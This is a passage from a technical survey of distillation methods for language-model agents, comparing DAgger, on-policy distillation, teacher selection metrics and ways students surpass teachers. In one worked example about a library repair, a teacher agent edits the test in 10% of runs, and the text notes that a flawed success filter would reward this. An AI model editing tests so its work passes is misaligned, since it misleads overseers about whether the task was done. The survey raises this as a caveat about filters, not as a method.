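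Whose text the student trains on and the direction of KL are separate choices, and only the first addresses covariate shift. Supervised fine-tuning uses forward KL on the teacher's text, while on-policy distillation (OPD) usually uses reverse KL on the student's. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) also describes a variant that uses forward KL on the student's text.

When training uses text the student wrote, the teacher has to judge histories that are unfamiliar to it. Li, Zuo and colleagues had a teacher continue maths solutions that a student had begun. After 1,000 tokens from the student, the teacher's continuation was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points more accurate. A teacher's scores can therefore mislead late in a long run, even if the teacher would have solved the problem from the start.

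### What each method needs from the teacher

| Method | What the teacher supplies | When |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Complete runs, as text | Once, in advance |
| DAgger | Its next action, as text | On request, after every history |
| SCoRe | The place of the earliest error and a corrected step, as text | On request, after a failed attempt |
| On-policy expert corrections | Every action after the takeover, as text | On request, in the middle of a run |
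| OPD | Probabilities for tokens in the student's text | Throughout training |

A closed model can usually serve as the teacher for every method in this table except OPD. The methods that need answers on request also require continued access to the teacher, so a developer can't use them with old trajectories alone. SCoRe also requires the teacher to find a mistake in another model's work. A single intervention used about 800 tokens on maths tasks and 1,300 on search tasks, including what the teacher read.

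### How the methods compare on agent tasks

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared several of these methods on programming tasks. In their version of DAgger, a random draw at each turn decides whether the student's or the teacher's action goes to the environment, and the teacher's share shrinks during training. The teacher also writes its own action at every turn, whichever model acts, and the student trains on those actions. A second version lets the student act up to some turn and the teacher from then on. The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, and the students had 4 and 8 billion parameters. These are the shares of 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the students solved:

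| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| OPD | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beats OPD by 17 or 18 tasks, a modest lead for one benchmark, but it does so with both students. The reinforcement learning result is harder to compare because that method trained on only 293 tasks, while the others used 2,338.

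Li, Qiang and colleagues also checked whether DAgger reduced drift as intended, by measuring the reverse KL per token between the smaller student and the teacher on the student's own runs. With demonstrations, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then climbed to 0.126 as training continued, so further imitation of the teacher's runs made the student less like the teacher on its own runs. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. Early in training, the OPD student failed so often that the teacher was mostly scoring runs with little chance of success. After about 3,000 training samples, the OPD student solved 13% of a 100-task subset, compared with 20% for the DAgger student.

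Asking a large teacher for so many answers costs money. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares ways to spend a teacher budget after a student has learned from initial demonstrations. The developer can buy more demonstrations, or cut the student's runs at random points and have the teacher continue from there, for a few steps or to the end. The cost includes all of the teacher's work, even on runs that a filter later rejects.

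Short continuations were usually better value. On OpenThoughts-TB-Dev, a set of 70 command-line tasks, three teacher steps per continuation gave a score 5.4 points above the best student trained only on demonstrations, at 83% lower teacher cost. The 95% confidence interval for that gain is wide (0.4 to 10.4 points). On HotpotQA, two steps gave a gain of 0.5 points at 20% lower teacher cost. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulator, the student clearly improved on its starting point only when the teacher continued to the end. Even then, the student's lead over the best student trained on demonstrations was only 1.1 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

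A single teacher step was often too little. On the command-line tasks, three steps cost 11% more than one but scored 7.8 points higher, perhaps because one action doesn't show how to complete a recovery. The end of a long continuation can also be poor training material. On HotpotQA, the developer asked the teacher to continue only failed runs and kept the successful continuations. Dropping everything after the third teacher step removed 1.6% of the training tokens and raised accuracy by 0.3 points, probably because long continuations come from a teacher that is struggling.

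Short continuations also beat OPD in an ALFWorld test with a student of only 0.5 billion parameters. The student began at 71.5% on rooms it hadn't seen. Three-step continuations raised this to 77.2% with 0.67 hours of GPU time, while OPD peaked at 72.9% in a 9.9-hour run.

*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) offers one explanation for OPD's weaker results. When a model predicts a token, its input contains the earlier turns and the part of the current action already written. DAgger takes the earlier turns from the student but lets the teacher write the whole action. OPD takes both from the student, so the teacher may have to continue a bad command that the student has half written.

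Gao and colleagues tested all four combinations. Teacher and student started as the same model, and only the teacher received written guidance about the task, so differences in size or original training couldn't affect the comparison. Every student learned from the teacher's token probabilities with forward KL. These are the success rates for Qwen3-8B, in per cent:

| Source of history | Source of current action | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
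|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 81.7 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| Student | Teacher | 81.1 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| Teacher | Student | 79.8 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Student | Student | 74.5 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 58.9 |

Across three models and four environments, combining student histories with teacher actions worked best in 10 of 12 cases, and taking both histories and actions from the student worked worst in all 12. The main pattern also held with reverse KL.

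Gao and colleagues then looked at the training examples. Between 83% and 85% of the student's histories contained an uncorrected earlier error, compared with 14% to 19% of the teacher's, so the student's histories offered many more chances to learn a repair. But the teacher was worse at making the repair when it had to finish an action the student had started. After such histories, 80% of the actions by Qwen3-8B, the teacher, were appropriate when it wrote the whole action, compared with 56% when it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's command.

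Text written entirely by the student was still useful. With Qwen3-14B, an equal mixture of all four combinations beat training only on student histories with teacher actions by 0.5 to 3.3 points. The best schedule that Gao and colleagues tried put most of the teacher's own runs in the first half of training and most of the student's own text in the second. By then the student makes fewer mistakes, so the teacher more often has a sensible action to continue.

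## Does a stronger teacher make a better student?

Whatever the training method, a developer has to choose a teacher. Among models that can all do the training tasks, the one with the highest score often isn't the best teacher, and in some experiments it was the worst. The better-teacher claim, which implies choosing the model that solves the most tasks, still can't be entirely wrong, because a model that solves nothing produces no successful runs to train on.

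### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

At first, some doubted that a small model could learn much from a strong one. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, developers fine-tuned small open models on its answers, and some reported nearly matching it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of training text, largely ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. However, the imitation models did no better than their base models on tests of factual knowledge and programming, and more training text sometimes made them worse.

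The students had copied ChatGPT's style. When asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, a student wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong. Narrow imitation worked much better. A student trained on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of that kind. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

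Reasoning distillation was more successful. Guo and colleagues trained students on DeepSeek-R1's output, and those students became much better at hard maths and programming problems. By then the base models were stronger, the training text concentrated on problems with checkable answers, and the teacher's solutions included intermediate steps. It's hard to say how much each change contributed, but the success fits the 2023 result for narrow imitation. Developers then had several strong reasoning models to learn from and had to work out which one to use.

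### Four teachers, one set of tasks

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* contains the most detailed comparison of teachers for agents. It introduces Terminal-Lego, a set of 15,389 command-line tasks based on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned each question into instructions, input files, a reference solution and tests, and the researchers kept only the tasks whose reference solution passed the tests.

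Four models then attempted the tasks in the same harness, Terminus-2, which gives a model a single terminal and no other tools. The researchers took 8,100 of each teacher's successful runs on tasks that all four had solved. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on each set and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. The two students scored 2.5% and 3.4% without this training.

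| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Turns per run | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

All four teachers helped, but Claude, by far the strongest, helped least, and DeepSeek, the weakest, helped most. Claude's score on the official leaderboard with this harness is lower, at 62.9, but still the highest of the four. GLM-5 outscored Qwen3.5-Plus and taught at least as well, so the order isn't simply reversed. Claude's and DeepSeek's larger students differ by only four or five tasks out of 89, though the gap between their smaller students is similar.

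DeepSeek took about twice as many turns as Claude, so its runs might have helped because they were longer or because they contained more mistakes and recoveries. To test this, the researchers had DeepSeek attempt 1,100 hard tasks five times each, and trained students on either the shortest or the longest successful run for each task. The longest runs contained more errors, but the 32B student trained on them scored slightly lower (12.7%, against 13.9% with the shortest runs).

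In a second test, the researchers removed runs with error messages in the terminal output and kept the 1,700 tasks for which all four teachers still had a run. DeepSeek's 32B student scored 19.1%, ahead of GLM-5's (15.4%), Qwen3.5-Plus's (11.2%) and Claude's (10.5%). Its score fell by only 1.5 points, although its training set was four fifths smaller. These tests make errors an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out length entirely. DeepSeek still took 5.4 turns in the error-free runs, compared with Claude's 2.9, so its student had more actions to learn from.

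### Looking before acting

The researchers think the teachers differ mainly in how often they look at a file or folder before doing something to it. They measure this with the Targeted Observation Ratio (TOR). Let A be the commands in a run that act on something, for example by editing a file or running a script, and let O be the commands that only inspect, for example by listing a folder or printing a file. Then:

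TOR = |{a ∈ A : some o ∈ O comes before a and concerns the same path}| / |A|

Suppose the agent repairing the library prints a source file and edits it. It then edits a settings file, creates a wrapper and runs an install script without first looking at those files or their folders. One of its four actions follows a relevant observation, so its TOR is 25%.

In the Terminal-Lego runs, TOR was 13.4% for DeepSeek, 7.3% for GLM-5, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 2.5% for Claude, and the scores of their 32B students followed the same order. One plausible reason is that a very capable model can often guess a file's contents correctly, but a student that copies the guess without the knowledge behind it will be wrong more often.

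Comparing only four teachers isn't enough to show that TOR itself matters, so the researchers also varied TOR in several ways. They first compared sets of DeepSeek's successful runs on the same hard tasks. A 32B student trained on runs with an average TOR of 14.3% scored 14.6%, while one trained on runs with an average of 11.1% scored 11.8%.

Next they masked the turns that only inspect, so the student still saw them in the history but didn't learn to write them. The 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Because this also removed about 40% of the turns from the loss, the researchers ran a fairer comparison that masked equal numbers of turns. Masking half of the observations related to a later action lowered the score to between 17% and 18%, while masking as many unrelated observations lowered it only to 19.7%.

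In the most convincing test, the researchers told Claude to inspect the environment thoroughly before changing anything and collected new runs on the same 8,100 tasks. Claude's TOR rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and its 32B student's score rose from 15.4% to 19.5%, close to the score of DeepSeek's student. Claude's own success rate on the Terminal-Lego tasks also rose, from 88.7% to 95.4%. A developer may therefore be able to improve a strong teacher with a better prompt instead of replacing it.

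If the habit of checking is what students learn, failed runs should teach it too. The researchers trained students on 2,500 failed DeepSeek runs. The 32B student reached 16.1%, slightly more than the one trained on 8,100 successful Claude runs. The 8B student reached only 3.5%, barely above its untrained score. These results are not a good reason to drop the outcome filter. *CLI-Universe* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on other command-line tasks and also tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It reports 33.4% with 6,000 successful runs and 28.2% with 10,000 runs that included failures.

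### How far the result reaches

Using only tasks that all four teachers solved is a good way to isolate the quality of their runs, but it also removes a strong teacher's most obvious advantage, solving tasks the others can't. This advantage was small on Terminal-Lego, where Claude solved 88.7% of the tasks and DeepSeek about 84%. On harder tasks, a weak teacher might produce few successful runs, however instructive they were.

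Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the tasks, so it may have found their file names and layouts unusually easy to guess. If so, its low TOR would partly reflect these tasks rather than its usual behaviour. TOR is also a rough measure because it compares file paths, so it can't show whether the agent needed to look or drew the right conclusion from what it saw. Every student was a Qwen3 model tested on one benchmark, so the ranking of teachers could differ for another family of students or kind of work.

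Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *OpenThoughts-Agent*. They trained Qwen3-8B on runs from different teachers, tested it on three agent benchmarks, and concluded that the model with the best benchmark results is not necessarily the best teacher. The student was again a Qwen3 model, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 was one of the three benchmarks, but the training tasks were different.

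The choice of tasks may matter more than the choice of teacher. Raoof and colleagues used the same teacher with 95 different sources of tasks, and the student's score on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0% to 32%. No other stage of their pipeline made as much difference. In *CLI-Universe*, replacing Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher lowered the student's score by 2.2 points, whereas leaving out any one part of the procedure for building and checking tasks lowered it by 3 to 6 points.

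### Small students and long reasoning

The best teacher also depends on the student. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. In one comparison the solutions came from a 3-billion-parameter or a 72-billion-parameter teacher. In another, both teachers had 32 billion parameters, but one wrote short solutions and the other wrote long ones with more checking and reconsidering. These are the average scores on five sets of maths problems for the six students from the Qwen2.5 family:

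| Student | Small teacher | Large teacher | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 49.9 | 52.9 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| 32 billion | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

Li, Yue and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short reasoning, and larger ones learned more from long reasoning. The four students from Meta's Llama family showed the same split. The evidence on teacher size is weaker, because only three of the ten students did better with the small teacher, one of them by 0.8 points. Some of the differences also depend on very few problems. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 3.1 points higher with short reasoning,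 but two AIME 2024 problems account for 1.3 of those points.

Size itself may not be the cause. In the same study, a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths had much less trouble with long reasoning than a general model of the same size, and base models had more trouble than models already trained to follow instructions. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students lack the background knowledge to follow a strong teacher.

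They also found that training on long reasoning, or on a large teacher's solutions, mostly changed how likely the student was to use words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". This looks like the copying of style that Gudibande and colleagues had found two years earlier. In a reasoning model, however, "wait" often introduces a check of earlier work, so copying the word can also change the student's method, provided the student can find the mistakes it checks for.

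### Measuring how well a run suits a student

In a larger study of maths reasoning, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested all 55 combinations of 11 teachers and 5 students. Each teacher solved the same 5,000 problems, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure three times. The table shows average scores on four maths benchmarks for seven of the teachers and two of the students.

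| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B student | Qwen2.5-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 30 billion | 92.3 | 77.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 91.1 | 77.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 88.3 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4 billion | 87.3 | 76.8 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 85.2 | 77.4 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 82.5 | 74.6 | 34.2 |
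| Magistral-Small | 24 billion | 71.0 | 68.8 | 30.6 |

The top-scoring teacher was a decent choice for every student but not the best for any. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 17 points higher than Magistral-Small, yet both students did better with Magistral-Small. Across all pairs, the rank correlation between a teacher's score and its student's score averaged only 0.23, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between a teacher's size and its student's score was 0.01.

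Yang and colleagues propose a better predictor. They argue that a useful solution should be one the student would be unlikely to write but could nearly have written. For each token tₖ in the teacher's text, surprisal is −log p(tₖ), where p is the student's probability before training. The token's rank is 1 if it is the student's top choice, 2 if it is the second choice, and so on. The Rank-Surprisal Ratio (RSR) of a trajectory x is:

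RSR(x) = Σₖ min(rank(tₖ), 100) / Σₖ surprisal(tₖ)

A lower ratio of rank to surprisal is better, which favours text that is neither too familiar nor too strange to the student. A token with probability 0.9 under the student has rank 1 and surprisal 0.105, so on its own it would give a ratio of 9.5. A token with probability 0.0001 that ranks 500th counts as rank 100 and has surprisal 9.2, which gives 10.9. But a token with probability 0.1 that ranks second has surprisal 2.3, which gives 0.87.

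The average RSR of a teacher's solutions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the student's final score, ignoring the sign, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone. When Yang and colleagues chose the solution with the lowest RSR out of 33 candidates for each problem, four of the five students did better than with any single teacher. A developer can also estimate RSR from 200 solutions per teacher, which takes much less compute than training a student on each teacher's data. However, lowering the limit on ranks from 100 to 50 cuts the correlation to 0.70, so part of the good fit may come from choosing a limit that suited these models. The training data were all maths solutions, so it is unclear whether RSR can also predict how well agents learn.

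The Terminal-Lego results show why the maths study's finding may be hard to transfer. DeepSeek's runs were the best training material but also the hardest to imitate, with a final training loss of 0.18 compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for the other teachers. In the maths study, solutions from GPT-OSS were also unfamiliar to the students but made poor training material. Text can be unfamiliar because it contains a useful habit the student lacks, such as checking files before editing them, or just because the teacher writes very differently.

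### When the teacher scores the student's own text

In on-policy distillation (OPD), a mismatch between teacher and student can undo the student's earlier gains. Li, Zuo and colleagues tested two teachers, both small models that Guo and colleagues had trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The student, JustRL-1.5B, was the 1.5-billion-parameter model after further reinforcement learning. With the original 1.5-billion-parameter model as its teacher, the student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning, which is unsurprising because that teacher was weaker. But the 7-billion-parameter teacher, which scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, drove the student back to almost exactly the same level.

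This can happen because OPD trains the student to match the teacher, whether or not that makes the student's answers more accurate. The two teachers had learned from the same data and assigned nearly the same probabilities to the student's text. The larger one scored higher, probably because its size let it use the same way of reasoning better. The student could copy that way of reasoning but not the extra size, and copying it overwrote what the student had learned from reinforcement learning.

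Reversing the roles gave the opposite result. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model closed more than 80% of the gap between them. With the slightly stronger 7-billion-parameter teacher, it didn't improve at all. Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that a teacher helps only if its reasoning resembles the student's and it has learned something the student hasn't. They measure resemblance as the share of most probable next tokens that the two models have in common. This share rose from about 72% to 91% during training in successful runs and stayed flat in failed ones.

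Additional training can give a teacher the new knowledge it needs. After more reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter teacher taught the 1.5-billion-parameter student much better, and the same was true of a pair of Qwen models. In these cases the stronger teacher produced the better student, but what helped was the knowledge it had gained after the two models' training diverged.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, ask whether the teacher's scores favour the student's correct solutions. With p for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's, the teacher's average score for a solution y of length |y| is:

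s(y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ [ log q(yₜ | hₜ) − log p(yₜ | hₜ) ]

The informativeness of the teacher is the difference between two averages over solutions the student writes:

I = E[ s(y) | y is correct ] − E[ s(y) | y is incorrect ]

If correct solutions average −0.2 and incorrect ones −0.1, then I is −0.1 and the teacher penalises the student more for being right.

The student in Wang and colleagues' main experiment was the base version of Qwen3-1.7B. The strongest of the four teachers, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning, averaged 65.4 on seven maths benchmarks, but its informativeness stayed negative throughout training. A 1.7-billion-parameter teacher with the same kind of extra training averaged only 50.2, but its informativeness rose from below zero to positive. Its student averaged 28.1, while the stronger teacher's student averaged 26.7. Wang and colleagues describe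 the stronger teacher's student as stuck near 2% on one competition, AIME 2025, but their results table gives it 9.4% with ordinary OPD and 13.5% with an improved version. The strongest teacher was therefore probably only a somewhat worse choice, especially as the untrained student averaged just 4.5.

The two studies disagree on whether informativeness can identify bad teachers in advance. Li, Zuo and colleagues examined the 7-billion-parameter teacher that had failed to improve its student. Given a random correct solution and a random incorrect one, this teacher scored the correct one higher 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the teacher that succeeded. They suggest that the failing teacher's scores for individual tokens may pull the student in conflicting directions and partly cancel out, though they haven't tested this. Negative informativeness is a reasonable warning sign, but a student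 may fail to learn even when the value is positive.

The problem also affects small agents that use tools. In *SOD* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student learned less through OPD from a 14-billion-parameter teacher than from a 4-billion-parameter one. When the paper's proposed method adjusted how much the teacher's scores counted at each step, the student learned more from the larger teacher than from the smaller one.

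### Getting more from a strong teacher

Stronger teachers do help when the student is capable enough. Every Qwen2.5 student with at least 7 billion parameters scored 3 to 7 points higher after learning from the 72-billion-parameter teacher than from the 3-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with a version of Qwen3-1.7B that had already received further training. This time the 4-billion-parameter teacher produced the better student on three of four competitions, though the average lead was only about a point.

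A model can be a useful teacher without scoring higher than its student. In *SWE-growth* (2026), a teacher that solved 192 of 688 programming tasks helped its student improve from 195 to 208, because the method trains on tasks where the teacher does better.

For programming agents, *SWE-OPD* (2026) reports gains on three versions of SWE-bench when a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model taught a 9-billion-parameter one with reverse KL. When a newer GLM model taught a 106-billion-parameter GLM student, training with reverse KL collapsed, but a different objective improved all three scores. A failure like this can be mistaken for a bad choice of teacher when the training method is at fault.

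Fine-tuning the student before OPD can reduce a mismatch. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 200,000 maths solutions written by the teacher before starting OPD. The student began OPD sharing more of its likely tokens with the teacher, and it ended with clearly higher accuracy than a student that went straight to OPD. The fine-tuned student had also seen far more of the teacher's work, so the comparison doesn't show that this is the best use of a fixed budget. Limiting how much any single token can count in the teacher's score adds almost no overhead. With this limit, the student of Wang and colleagues' strongest teacher improved from 26.7 to 28.1.

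Small students learn well from a mix of easy and hard material. Li, Yue and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student on one long solution for every four short ones. The student averaged 45.9, compared with 43.4 after training on short solutions alone and 40.3 on long ones alone.

A developer can also rewrite the teacher's text for the student. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model trained to do this for DeepSeek-R1's maths solutions. The model was rewarded for reasoning that was predictable to the student, still led to the original answer, and contained no abandoned attempts. About 8,800 of the 30,000 solutions contained such attempts, and only those needed rewriting. Training on the resulting set raised three students' average maths scores by about 2.4 points compared with training on the original solutions.

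The effect on the 7-billion-parameter student was larger outside maths. Its average on science and general-knowledge questions was 70.0 before training, 56.3 after training on the original solutions and 71.1 after training on the partly rewritten set. Rewriting may not be the main reason for this difference. In another comparison, Luo, Mao and colleagues replaced the flawed solutions with new ones from the small model they had used as the starting point for their rewriter. The student trained on this set scored 70.5 on the same questions, but its maths score was 2.8 points lower than that of the student trained on the rewritten set. Avoiding text that is very unlike the student's own seems to preserve its existing knowledge, while the rewritten solutions keep more of what the student can learn from the strong teacher.

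These experiments didn't include agents, but *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) reports a similar result for a robot planner. Some of the teacher's responses relied on memory that the student wouldn't have. When the researchers excluded those responses from the training targets, the student's success rate rose from 18.1% to 55.2%. When they instead rewrote the responses and kept the ones that a judge accepted, it reached 64.6%. However, rewriting also left about 50% more responses to train on, and after a similar number of training steps its lead was smaller, at 60.2% to 55.2%.

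## Can a student do better than its teacher?

The students trained by Mangannavar and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues slightly outperformed their teachers. But the ceiling claim does hold for a perfect copy, and the reason it holds also shows how an imperfect copy can outperform its teacher.

### When the ceiling holds

Let P(τ) be the probability that an agent produces trajectory τ, and let R(τ) be 1 if τ solves the task and 0 otherwise. The agent's expected score is:

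J = Σ_τ P(τ) R(τ)

If a student gives each action the same probability as its teacher does after every history, it produces each trajectory with the same probability, so it gets exactly the teacher's score in the same harness. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for several teachers who each answer a random, equal share of the questions. A student that perfectly imitates this mixture gets the average of the teachers' scores, so it can't beat the best of them.

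Real training departs from perfect imitation in several ways:

- The student copies incompletely. It may pick up the teacher's good decisions sooner than its bad ones, or keep good habits of its own.
- The developer trains only on successful runs, which show the teacher at its best.
- The data come from several teachers who make different mistakes.
- The student also earns rewards from the environment, such as test results, and these can favour actions that the teacher would rarely take.

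Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, use Bayes' rule to show what filtering by success does to an agent's choices. Let Q(h, a) be the chance that a run succeeds if the agent takes action a after history h, and let V(h) be the chance of success before it chooses. Among successful runs, the probability of the action is:

π(a | h, success) = π(a | h) · Q(h, a) / V(h)

Suppose that after the failed test suite in the library repair, the teacher undoes the broad replacement in 60% of runs, patches the one broken place in 30% and edits the test in 10%. These choices succeed 90%, 50% and 0% of the time, so the teacher succeeds in 69% of runs from this point. Among the runs that pass the filter, the shares of the three choices are 78%, 22% and 0%. A student that copies these shares and is otherwise as good as the teacher succeeds in 81% of runs. This improvement depends on the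 filter judging success correctly. If edited tests always passed, the share of runs that edit the test would rise from 10% before filtering to about 13% after.

### Several teachers with different mistakes

Three teachers face the same decision. Each takes the right action 40% of the time and one particular wrong action, different for each teacher, 60% of the time. A student that imitates all three equally gives the right action a probability of 40% and each wrong action 20%. If it samples from these probabilities, it is right 40% of the time, like its teachers. If it always takes its most probable action, it is always right, although each teacher would always be wrong under the same rule. But if all three teachers make the same mistake, the student gives that mistake a probability of 60%, and always makes it when taking its most probable action.

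Lowering the sampling temperature shifts probability toward the most likely actions, until in the limit the student always takes the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the teachers, and in their setting a student can't beat its best teacher without it. A low temperature also helps a student whose only teacher makes random mistakes, though that teacher could improve just as much by lowering its own temperature.

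Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of game records from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or any reward for winning. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, but the third didn't surpass the players it learned from.

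In the 1000-rated model's games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised a chess engine's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some positions. So most of the benefit probably came from avoiding a few serious blunders. Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because stronger players make less varied moves, which leaves fewer mistakes for a vote to cancel. They found less variety in the stronger players' data, but could measure it only in positions that occurred many times. They point out that removing mistakes isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

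*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the voting effect by fine-tuning GPT-2 on text about invented people and places. With 100 simulated experts who each knew 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong independently, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The paper also describes two other ways a student can beat every teacher. It can learn each subject mainly from the teachers who know it, if those teachers write about it more often than the others do. It can also combine facts from different teachers to answer a question that none of them could.

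An outcome filter should help with the first of these when a developer collects runs from several models, because the models that are good at a task supply most of the runs that pass. Many agents learn from only one teacher, though, and need another way to surpass it.

### Rising above one teacher and falling back

Zhong and colleagues found that a student can overtake its only teacher during on-policy distillation (OPD) and then lose much of its lead. They trained Google's Gemma-4-E4B with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 as its teacher. On 274 household tasks from ALFWorld, the teacher scored 68.9%. During training, the student rose from 16.5% to 82.8% and then fell to 73.7%. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen student, whose teacher scored 80.0%, rose from 11.6% to 86.1% and then fell to 80.7%. Zhong and colleagues call this distillation overshoot, and it occurred in 9 of 11 runs with several versions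 of OPD.

Their main experiments use forward KL on the student's text. Let z_v be the student's raw score for token v, p(v) the student's probability and q(v) the teacher's. The gradient is:

∂KL(q ‖ p)/∂z_v = p(v) − q(v)

Training lowers the score of a token whenever the student gives it more probability than the teacher does, even if the student's run succeeded. It therefore corrects the student's weak decisions but also makes its successful ones less likely. In a task that involved heating an apple, the student's probability of going to the microwave rose from 0.00009 to 0.87 over 15 updates. Its probability of then heating the apple fell from 0.82 to 0.58, because the teacher gave that action a probability of only 0.076. If the task consisted of just these two decisions, the student's chance of success would still have risen from almost zero to about 50%.

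Zhong and colleagues capture this in a model with two decisions, both of which must be right. The teacher gets each right with probability 0.83, so it succeeds 0.83 × 0.83 = 68.9% of the time. The student starts at 0.99 on the first decision and 0.10 on the second, so it succeeds 9.9% of the time. Following the gradient, each of its probabilities changes at the rate:

dpᵢ/dt = λᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(qᵢ − pᵢ)

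Here λᵢ is how fast training changes decision i. Zhong and colleagues set it to 0.025 for the first decision and 1 for the second. The student's second probability approaches 0.83 while its first is still close to 0.99, and success peaks at 82.0%. With more training, the first probability also drops towards 0.83, and success returns to 68.9%. The loss falls throughout, so a developer who watches only the loss can't see the student getting worse.

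The real runs showed a similar pattern. Between update 5 and its peak at update 15, the Qwen student's gains in success across tasks added up to the equivalent of 189 tasks, and its losses to 7. After the peak, it gained 86 and lost 101. Most of the losses were on tasks the teacher usually failed. The student's success rate on these tasks fell from 57.4% at update 15 to 30.9% by the end of training.

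The two-decision model is only an illustration. Zhong and colleagues chose its learning rates to produce a clear peak, and it assumes the student begins with a strength the teacher lacks. In the Gemma run they examined, the successful actions that the teacher disfavoured had a median probability of only 0.002 under the student before training. The student picked up most of these strengths during distillation, which the two-decision model doesn't explain.

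### Keeping the gains

Stopping training at the peak keeps only some of the gains, because different tasks peak at different times. The Gemma student was best at examining objects after 15 updates and at heating and cooling them after 30.

Zhong and colleagues propose Success-Preserving On-Policy Distillation (SPOD). When an action comes from a successful run and the teacher assigns it a lower probability than the student does, SPOD removes the teacher's term from the loss. Updates for other decisions can still make the action less likely, so SPOD also adds a penalty whenever the action's probability is below 0.5. All other actions get the usual on-policy distillation loss.

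The penalty works better without the teacher's term. In a one-decision model where the teacher gives a successful action a probability of 0.16, the student's probability for that action settles at 0.4 with both the penalty and the teacher's term, and reaches 0.5 without the teacher's term. On ALFWorld, removing the teacher's term produced most of the improvement, and the penalty added another 2 to 3 points.

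| Student and benchmark | Teacher | OPD, end of training | OPD, best checkpoint | SPOD, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, household tasks | 80.0 | 80.7 | 86.1 | 91.0 |
| Qwen, online shopping | 34.1 | 38.0 | 44.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen, science experiments | 42.4 | 41.3 | 44.4 | 55.9 |
| Gemma, household tasks | 68.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 88.9 |
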